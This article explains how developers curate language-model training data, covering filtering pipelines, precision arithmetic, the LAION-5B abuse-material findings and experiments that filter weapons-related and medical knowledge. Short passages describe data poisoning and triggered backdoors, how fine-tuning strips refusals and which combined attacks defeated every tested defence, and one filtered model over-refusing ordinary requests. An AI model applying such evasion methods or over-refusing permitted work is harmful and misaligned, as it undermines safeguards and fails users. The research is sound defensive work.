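# Curating training data for language models: effects on security, harmful content and bias

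## How training data shapes a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. It learns both facts and manners from the text its developers train it on, so their choice of text largely determines what the model knows, how it treats its users and what can go wrong. Curation means selecting, filtering, rewriting or labelling text before training starts. Much of it is the routine removal of spam, duplicates and broken pages, which waste computing time. More contentiously, developers also try to keep out instructions for making weapons, abusive writing and text planted by attackers, and they want to do so without discarding the writing of whole groups of people.

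### Learning by prediction

A model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", most of that probability should fall on "Paris". Training software compares the prediction with the token that really followed and computes a penalty, called the loss. For a document of T tokens the loss is

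L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T,

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6. After each batch of text the software shifts every weight slightly, in whichever direction would have lowered the loss. Repeated over a whole corpus (the collection of text a model trains on), these shifts leave the network with what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe as learned features, patterns that no programmer wrote in.

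The formula has one term per token, so a source counts roughly in proportion to its length and the number of times it appears. No term measures whether the text is true, legal or decent, so learning to predict a racist post lowers the loss, as does learning to predict a court judgment that quotes it. The model also learns to use the surrounding words to infer what kind of document it is continuing, so the same model can produce either kind of text.

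### The stages, and who supplies the text

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data. Most companies disclose little about their data, but the Allen Institute for AI has published every dataset behind its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient worked example.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens from 3.87 billion documents. General web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Most of the remainder is mathematical web pages and scientific papers, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. The data therefore comes from people who have published online, many of them without knowing that a model would learn from their writing. The developer decides which pages to keep and how often to repeat them. In one illustration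 from the paper, the worst 40% of pages are removed and the best 5% appear seven times.

Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually switch to a smaller, better corpus. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the share of science, code and reasoning text rises while the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, falls quickly. Some developers call this phase annealing and others call it midtraining. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), but *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the practice is widespread in leading models. Olmo 3's midtraining mix holds about 100 billion tokens. Just over a quarter of it is web pages, and well over half is synthetic, meaning other models wrote it or rewrote it from existing text.

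The midtraining phase matters more to a curator than its size suggests. A million tokens of bad text make up a share of Olmo 3's midtraining mix about sixty times as large as they would of its pretraining mix. Safety reviews also tend to rely on a distinction between pretraining and later training, which is less clear now that developers use question-and-answer material in midtraining that they once kept for later. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports roughly 0.93 trillion tokens of such material in its annealing phase, including a safety subset. Someone who inspects only the web corpus and the final instruction data will miss this material.

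Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not at doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Fine-tuning, which many developers call post-training, trains this model further on smaller, chosen datasets to shape how it behaves. It generally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from example requests paired with good answers. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), some organisations pay people to write these examples, but more often they convert older test questions with templates, and increasingly they have another model generate all the examples.

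Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers. An annotator picks the better of two responses to the same request, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the rejected one less so. Very few people may make these choices. Peking University built one widely used dataset with 28 internal annotators, as Ziems and colleagues report. An open volunteer project had more than 13,000 contributors, but 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. Some developers have a model make the comparisons using written principles, so whoever wrote the principles chooses the values.

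In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text. It attempts a task, a checker or a scoring model rewards or penalises the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Checkers work best where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and programming. The developer curates the tasks and the scoring rule instead of the text itself.

The stages differ greatly in size. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage, 150 billion in midtraining and the related training on long documents, and 45 billion in all of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning accounts for less than 1% of the text. As a rough rule, what a model knows comes from pretraining, while its propensities (what it tends to do with that knowledge) depend heavily on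 fine-tuning. The rule has exceptions, since a base model already has some propensities before fine-tuning, but much of the argument over curation depends on it.

### Common Crawl, and why nobody reads the corpus

Most of the web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose software copies web pages and releases the copies as free archives about once a month. Its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or about 420 terabytes of uncompressed content. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the software captured pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. It had never visited about a third of the addresses before, so a review of the previous month's archive would not have covered those pages.

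The archive is not a random sample of the web or of human writing. As Ziems and colleagues explain, the crawler works outwards from a list of addresses first crowdsourced in 2008, and the results favour English and sites such as news sites, wikis, blogs and others where users post. A small, active minority of users writes most of what is on the web, and people from wealthy, educated, Western countries are overrepresented among them. Hate speech and pornography are also common in the archive.

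For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 of these archives, containing 252.6 billion documents. They cut these to 38.8 billion using simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, language and known spam sites, then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would take one person almost 38,000 years to read at five tokens a second, day and night. Ten thousand reviewers, each judging one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than three years for the final mix and about 210 for the raw pool.

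Reading a sample of the documents can reveal common problems but usually misses rare ones. If one document in a million contains something dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, while a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would contain nearly 3,900. Curators therefore rely on automatic filters, mainly blocklists and classifiers. Blocklists are lists of words or web addresses that get a document removed or sent for review. Classifiers are models that score text for a property such as toxicity or quality. Both make mistakes, and at this scale even a small error rate produces millions of errors.

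### Three kinds of vulnerability

Some of what a model learns is dual-use knowledge, meaning technical knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at assisting with harmful biology as well as with medicine. This creates a vulnerability because a model that refuses a direct request still has the knowledge, and users can sometimes extract it by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The vulnerability can exist even if no attacker has touched the training data, since the knowledge comes from legitimate and often valuable text.

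Refusals are also vulnerable because developers train them into a model mostly through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can remove them. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot control what happens to the copies or recall them. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models hosted on the company's own systems. Tamper resistance measures how much further training a safeguard withstands before the ability it removed returns.

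In data poisoning, an attacker adds text to a training set to change how the trained model behaves. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes it as a training-time attack, as distinct from manipulating a finished model through its inputs, and warns that fine-tuning may be susceptible too. The institute also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), meant to give the field a common vocabulary. An attacker may seek a general effect, such as false answers on some subject, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because a backdoored model can behave normally on every test that lacks the trigger.

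A filter built for one of these problems may do nothing about another. Poisoned text can be free of both toxic language and dangerous chemistry. A model trained on data with the dangerous chemistry removed can still stop refusing harmful requests after a little retraining.

### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" is at least as broad a term, and claims about debiased data are hard to judge without knowing which meaning is intended. One kind of bias occurs when text written by members of a group is missing or scarce in the corpus, even if the corpus contains many descriptions of the group by outsiders. A developer can measure this kind of bias, at least roughly, without training a model.

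A language model can produce stereotyped or hostile output about a group. It can also perform worse for a group, for example by misunderstanding questions in a dialect or translating a minority language badly. Ziems and colleagues classify stereotyping as a representational harm and unequal performance as a quality-of-service harm, and point out that either can lead to unequal access to jobs, credit or services when an institution uses the model to make decisions. Missing text can contribute to both harms, but a model that understands a dialect poorly doesn't necessarily produce stereotyped or hostile output about its speakers.

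The same filter can reduce a model's hostile output about a group and make the model worse at interpreting what that group's members write. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crawl has 10,000 pages containing a certain slur. Abusers wrote 7,000 of them, and members of the targeted group wrote the other 3,000, quoting the word, discussing it or using it among themselves. The group wrote 12,000 pages in the whole crawl. A blocklist entry for the slur deletes all 10,000 pages. The model then has far less abuse to imitate, so its output about the group may well improve. But the filter has also removed a quarter of the group's pages, so the model may interpret its members' writing less accurately. An evaluation that measures only hostile output would miss this second effect.

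### Why not remove the knowledge afterwards?

Every training document changes the same weights in a language model, and what the model learns about a pathogen is mixed with what it learns about biology in general. Because the harmful parts are not stored separately, developers can't train on everything and simply delete them later.

Retraining a model without the offending text would remove what it learned from that text, but would cost as much as the original training. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors to pretrain their larger model, which is small by industry standards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, that use further training to try to suppress one chosen ability. Bengio and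 colleagues judge that current versions can lack robustness and have unintended effects on other abilities. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in place. Separate software that screens requests and answers can work well while the developer runs the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

Filtering data before training avoids having to remove knowledge later, because the model never trains on the filtered-out text. The model may still piece a fact together from sources that the filter let through, or a user may supply the missing document in a request. Bengio and colleagues also caution that the link between a model's training data and its capabilities is not fully understood. Filtering also requires a developer to decide what counts as dangerous, abusive or worthless before doing most of the computing, since building the base model took over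 90% of the computing used for Olmo 3. A developer who finds a mistake afterwards can only train the model again or rely on the same imperfect repairs.

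## How filters work and how often they err

Developers usually run fast checks on every page first, then run slower ones on the pages that remain. The order below is typical, though pipelines vary and some repeat a step. Errors accumulate because a page that one stage wrongly removes never reaches a later stage that might have kept it.

### From crawl to clean text

The filter that takes the least computation uses only a page's web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score based on suspicious words in each address. Blocklists work well against sites that publish only pornography or spam, but they miss harmful posts on mainstream sites and new sites that nobody has listed yet. Scoring the words in an address can also remove innocent pages, such as a clinic's advice on sexual health.

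Extraction software then strips out menus, adverts and formatting code and keeps the text. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted version, but *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that two other extraction programs each raised a combined benchmark score by at least 2.5 points compared with that version. One of the two ran eight times as fast as the other. Extraction errors are easy to overlook because the missing text doesn't appear in the output. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model, open-source extraction programs often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so the company wrote its own. Models that transcribe scanned documents sometimes repeat a phrase endlessly or produce text for a blank page.

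Language identification usually relies on a small, fast classifier that gives each page a probability for each language. The RefinedWeb pipeline discarded pages whose top language scored below 0.65, most of which contained no natural text. In a pipeline for an English model, this step also removes everything in other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, started from the roughly 60% of documents that had failed an earlier dataset's test for English. Short pages and pages that mix languages give the classifier little evidence. A wrong label either removes the page or sends it to filters built for another language.

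The next filters are simple rules about properties such as a page's length, its average word length and the share of its lines that repeat. They need no trained model, and they catch menus, spam and machine-generated filler. But they are imprecise and can remove a lot of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a rule against repetition removed more than half of the tokens by itself. Code and mathematics are especially likely to be removed, because rules written for prose treat their symbols and repeated patterns as signs of junk. Reflection found that the standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the technical web pages it had chosen to keep, so it sorts pages by subject first and writes separate rules for each. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) also deletes bad lines within a document, so that it can keep the rest of the page.

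*DataComp-LM* explains that deduplication, the removal of copies, reduces memorisation and makes the corpus more varied. To remove exact copies, software computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text, and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step took Reflection from 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

Near-copies are harder to find, since comparing every pair among 97 billion documents would take about 5 × 10²¹ comparisons. The usual shortcut is MinHash, which treats each document as a set of short, overlapping runs of tokens. The similarity of two sets A and B is

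J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. A hash function turns every run into a number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each document. For two documents, the smallest numbers match with probability J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature, and the software then compares only documents whose signatures partly agree. Near-duplicate removal cut Reflection's English web text by 53%. The company accepts some false positives for the sake of speed, and the method can discard pages that share a template but differ in one important figure. It also misses translations and thorough paraphrases.

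### Filtering by content

None of these steps tests whether the text is harmful. Filters that do so vary in recall, the share of harmful documents they catch, and precision, the share of the documents they remove that were harmful. Some developers still do little of this filtering. Reflection reports removing "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data from its corpus, but defers filters for individual harms to future models.

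Keyword blocklists are the simplest option. They run quickly, and anyone can inspect the list, but high recall requires a long list, which causes many false alarms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to remove discussion of AI, deliberately favouring recall over precision. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the researchers considered the method probably unsuitable for production. Blocklists also miss harmful text that uses unlisted words, misspellings or another language. The final version of the FLUX pipeline omits the bad-word list that earlier versions used.

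Trained classifiers weigh all the words in a document instead of looking for a few. FastText is the most common type that needs little computing power. It represents each word and short phrase as a learned list of numbers, averages the lists, and scores the document from that average. It can process billions of pages on ordinary processors, but it largely ignores word order, so it gives almost the same score to "he condemned the attack and praised the victims" and "he praised the attack and condemned the victims".

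BERT-type classifiers are small language models that developers fine-tune to label text. They interpret each word using the words around it, so they can tell those two sentences apart, but they need far more computing and can process only a limited length of text at once. Developers usually split a long page into pieces and flag the page if any piece scores too high, which makes long pages more likely to trigger false alarms. If each piece of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of 20 pieces would have an 18% chance.

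A classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on the labels it learned from. Reflection tested a widely used public fastText classifier of text quality on a small, deliberately difficult set of good and bad documents. The classifier ranked the good document in a pair above the bad one 65% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A fastText classifier trained on Reflection's own labels did so 75% of the time, and a stronger model trained on the same labels did so 91% of the time. Reflection chose both the test documents and the definition of quality, which favours its own classifiers. But *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) also found large differences among Arabic quality classifiers trained on different data.

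Large language models can follow detailed written guidelines, but running one on billions of pages would cost too much. Developers instead have the large model label a sample, then train a small classifier to imitate it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4 Omni with this prompt identified harmful pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. Google's Perspective API, an established toxicity classifier, had 80% precision and 51% recall. The same prompt had a recall of only 23% with the smaller model Gemma 2 27B, so developers need to retest a prompt whenever they change the model.

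Even the 79% may be too high, because Mendu and colleagues drew most of their test pages from candidates selected by an earlier prompt, and those candidates exclude any harmful page that the prompt missed. They also trained a small classifier on GPT-4 Omni's labels, and it reached 88% precision and 81% recall. But those figures measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni, not with the experts, so copying the larger model's mistakes raises the classifier's scores.

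### Matching known illegal material

A curator can find copies of an already identified illegal image or document by matching fingerprints, without training a classifier. Cryptographic hashes, used for exact deduplication, change completely when a single pixel or character changes, while perceptual hashes stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes to compare images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. For text, MinHash signatures can match lightly edited copies of a known document.

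The best-known use of this method on training data involved LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images on the open web. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel of Stanford University said that an outside party had noticed suspicious content but could not get anyone to act. US institutions are generally not allowed to view such images, even to verify them. According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, the researchers therefore took links that LAION's safety classifier had flagged and submitted them to PhotoDNA.

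In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known abuse material in LAION's datasets. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes, classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, many of which outside parties later verified. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008, and said that LAION took its datasets down. The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only catalogued images and LAION's classifier would have missed some images before the matching began.

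The known images came partly from mainstream social media, so a blocklist of pornographic sites would not have removed them all. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking future datasets against known lists, if necessary through child-safety organisations. It also warns that an open dataset is hard to clean after release because no central authority hosts the data. In the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could easily share filters for abuse material and weapons protocols, and that no developer benefits from having such content in its corpus.

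### Why precision collapses when harmful text is rare

Hash matching produces few false alarms. Classifiers produce many more, and how much this matters depends on how rare the harmful documents are. Let π be the share of documents that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly removes. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

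Suppose that 100,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million are harmful, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 95,000 harmful documents, but it also removes 1% of the 99.9 million harmless ones, or 999,000 documents, so its precision is only about 9%. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

Running a keyword blocklist first can help. For example, the list might send 8.42 million documents to the classifier, including 98,000 of the harmful ones. The rates in this example come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which describes a filter for text related to biological weapons. Building it took less than 1% of the compute used to train their model.

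| | Classifier alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the classifier must score | 100,000,000 | 8,420,000 |
| Harmful documents caught | 95,000 | 93,100 |
| Harmful documents missed | 5,000 | 6,900 |
| Harmless documents removed | 999,000 | about 83,000 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 53% |

The two-stage result is optimistic because it assumes the classifier still wrongly removes only 1% of the harmless documents it scores. That rate would rise, because harmless documents that contain the keywords resemble harmful ones. At 5%, the filter would remove about 416,000 harmless documents and precision would fall to 18%. In the worst case, all 999,000 harmless documents that the classifier originally removed would contain the keywords, and the blocklist would save computation without improving precision.

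The same arithmetic makes published test scores misleading when harmful text is far more common in the test set than in use. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, describes a test set in which 43.7% of the examples are harmful. On traffic from real users, where the share was a few per cent, one classifier had a precision of only 11.4%, while another reached 77.7%.

Random samples from a corpus contain too few harmful documents to measure recall well. Reflection had this problem when it tested its detector for transcription loops. It tested extra pages of the kinds most likely to contain loops, then weighted each page to correct for the oversampling. Across the corpus, the detector had 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and it flagged just 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that only about one page in 200 was faulty. With so few faulty pages, precision was high only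 because the detector flagged so few clean ones.

### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually removes more harmless text. Combining classifiers involves a similar trade-off. The pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses the higher of two classifiers' scores for each document, so either classifier can trigger action. This raises recall but includes the false alarms of both.

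If the score is an accurate probability p that a document is harmful, the best threshold follows from the cost of each error. Removing the document makes sense when

p > C_removal / (C_removal + C_miss),

where C_removal is the cost of wrongly discarding a harmless document and C_miss is the cost of keeping a harmful one. If keeping a harmful document is 99 times as bad, the developer should remove everything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. In practice the costs are guesses, and the scores are often poor probabilities. A classifier that learned from a half-harmful training set will tend to overestimate the risk on ordinary web pages.

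*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested different thresholds on models of up to 521 million weights. Aggressive thresholds removed a larger share of the unwanted text than of the wanted text, but they also made the models worse at predicting the wanted text. The researchers concluded that low precision is tolerable if a developer can make up for the loss by training at a large enough scale. A developer with little text to spare, for instance in a less common language, is less able to do so.

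### When language and context mislead a filter

Whether a page is harmful often depends on its purpose. Mendu and colleagues separate toxic pages, which promote or enable harm, from topical ones, such as news reports, medical advice and studies of conspiracy theories. Most of the false positives from their small classifier were pages that reported a hateful statement or violent incident without endorsing it. The classifier detected toxic sexual content with 92% precision and 88% recall, but for hate and violence its precision was 59% and its recall 44%. Pornography has a distinctive vocabulary, while a hateful page and a news report about it may share most of their words.

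With dual-use knowledge, even the full page may not be enough to tell whether it is harmful. Classifiers also define harmful content differently. *Baszta* points out that some general safety classifiers flag privacy or copyright problems. A test that covers only violence or self-harm would count those flags as errors.

Multilingual text makes filtering harder. An English keyword list misses the same content in Polish, and a word that is offensive in one language may be harmless in another. Mendu and colleagues studied only English and warn that their categories omit cultural differences. For example, a page recommending head massages could offend readers in cultures that regard the head as sacred. Bengio and colleagues list multilingual text and cultural bias in moderation among the main obstacles to filtering. Even within a single language, filters can make more errors on some groups' writing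 than on others'.

### Alternatives to removal

Developers can also keep a flagged document and change what the model learns from it. One way is to give each token's term in the loss a weight:

L(θ) = −Σₜ wₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Ordinary training gives all text a weight of 1. Down-weighting gives doubtful text a weight between 0 and 1, so the model learns less from it. Showing the model that text less often has much the same effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes setting the weight to 0 for individual unwanted tokens. The model still uses those tokens as context for later ones, but is not trained to predict them. If the filter wrongly flags a sentence, the model loses the training on that sentence instead of the whole page.

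Tagging leaves the documents' sampling weights unchanged and adds a marker to harmful documents, so that the model learns to associate such text with the marker. When the model is in use, the developer can steer it away from that kind of text. A false positive does little damage because the document stays in the corpus, but any dangerous knowledge in correctly tagged documents also stays.

Developers can rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting them. *Safety Pretraining* used a model to rephrase such documents and add context explaining the potential harm, with the aim of keeping historical facts and scientific information. Rewriting takes more computing than deletion, and the model can introduce errors or leave in details that should be removed.

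Suppression goes further than removal by training the model to become worse at predicting unwanted text, roughly as if w were negative. *DETER* (2026) tested this with medical knowledge. A harmful document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data, where it works against the suppression. A harmless document that the classifier wrongly selects can do more damage than under removal, because the model may lose knowledge it would otherwise have learned from similar pages. *DETER* did not vary the classifier's quality, so it remains unknown how accurate the classifier must be for suppression to work safely.

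## Removing dangerous technical knowledge

Developers filter dangerous technical text out of training data so that a model never learns its contents. O'Brien and colleagues reason that a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them to stop refusing.

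Several large developers say they filter for this purpose. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model mentions filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of these developers had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it evaluated the result. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that companies withhold such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from experiments on models far smaller than the leading ones.

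### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed public study is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It targets "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology that is harmless enough to put in a public test but related to what a weapon-maker would need to know. It measures this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.

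The filter has two stages. To build the first, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the target topics. Software then searched every training document for these terms and approved those with fewer than two, which made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The second stage is a classifier that the researchers made by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, on 198,184 examples of target documents, ordinary biology and general text. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

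In pretraining, the researchers used only the blocklist for both of their main filtered models, and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in the later annealing phase, and only for the "weak" version of the filter, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The main results therefore depend heavily on a crude filter that discards a lot of harmless biology. The classifier is also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that its precision is 44% when its recall is 98%, so more than half of the documents it rejects are harmless.

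O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach that total. When the models scored each possible answer without being shown the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still beat chance in the ordinary multiple-choice format, although that format lets a model use clues in the wording of the options. The researchers found no net loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

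The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. The filtered models' scores improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful subject. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking also failed quickly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a user could remove that safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

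The experiment also exposed several weaknesses:

- **Knowledge in the prompt.** The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking did hinder the models from using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other.
- **Combined attacks.** Fine-tuning a model and then giving it the relevant passage defeated every defence in the study, including filtering together with circuit breaking.
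- **False documents.** The researchers had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the annealing data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that errors inserted one document at a time never added up to a coherent false belief.

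The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, and they did not train any model to hold a conversation. They expect their result to apply to precise facts found in few documents, but not to propensities such as toxicity.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers targeted text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of detecting it, from matching names on a list to prompting a large model with written rules.

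Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested the detectors on text that a language model had written. The prompted large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when they added the prompted model as a second check on the classifier's decisions, the language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. They used the small classifier alone.

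They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which they describe as a 33% reduction relative to chance. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores 25%. The share of above-chance performance that survives is

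(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

so the filter removed about a third of it. The calculation is correct, and subtracting chance makes sense because no filter could push a guessing model below 25% for long. But the figure is easy to misread. Raw accuracy fell by only 8.6% of its original value, and two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues also give each accuracy a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33% give or take about 6 percentage points.

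The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little of this knowledge to lose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that would answer most of the questions correctly. At the chosen threshold, filtering caused no significant drop in performance on chemistry, biology, prose or code, although results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge. They also don't report what share of the corpus they removed, so it is hard to tell why their effect was so much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

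### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents, but dangerous sentences can appear in otherwise harmless pages. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. For example, OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English pages, some of which quoted a little French, and researchers could get the model to write basic French.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous domain. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Medicine is far more common on the web than weapons research, so a filter might work better or worse on a rare subject.

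Labelling tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They picked out the features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

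They compared two ways of using the results. Loss masking gives the medical tokens a weight of zero in the loss, as described earlier. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical terms from how they help predict other words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

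Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that a model trained on filtered data predicts medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the computing. For the largest models, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30, and token removal produced one of more than 7,000.

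The larger figure needs some caution because it seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the model sizes tested. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its data, training computation grows with the square of the number of weights. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation would therefore have about 21 million weights, well below the smallest model in the study. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about 330 million weights, which is within the range tested.

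The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but scores in other subjects did not fall. Token-filtered models' answers to common health questions were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some were nonsense, and others were fluent but false and would be hazardous if people relied on them.

The method is sensitive to labelling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

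#### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

A developer who removes a subject from the training data may still want the model to decline questions about it, but a model that knows nothing about the subject might not recognise them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-weight chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

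Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar words, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for making finer distinctions. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train one to answer questions about neurology and refuse questions about infectious disease.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

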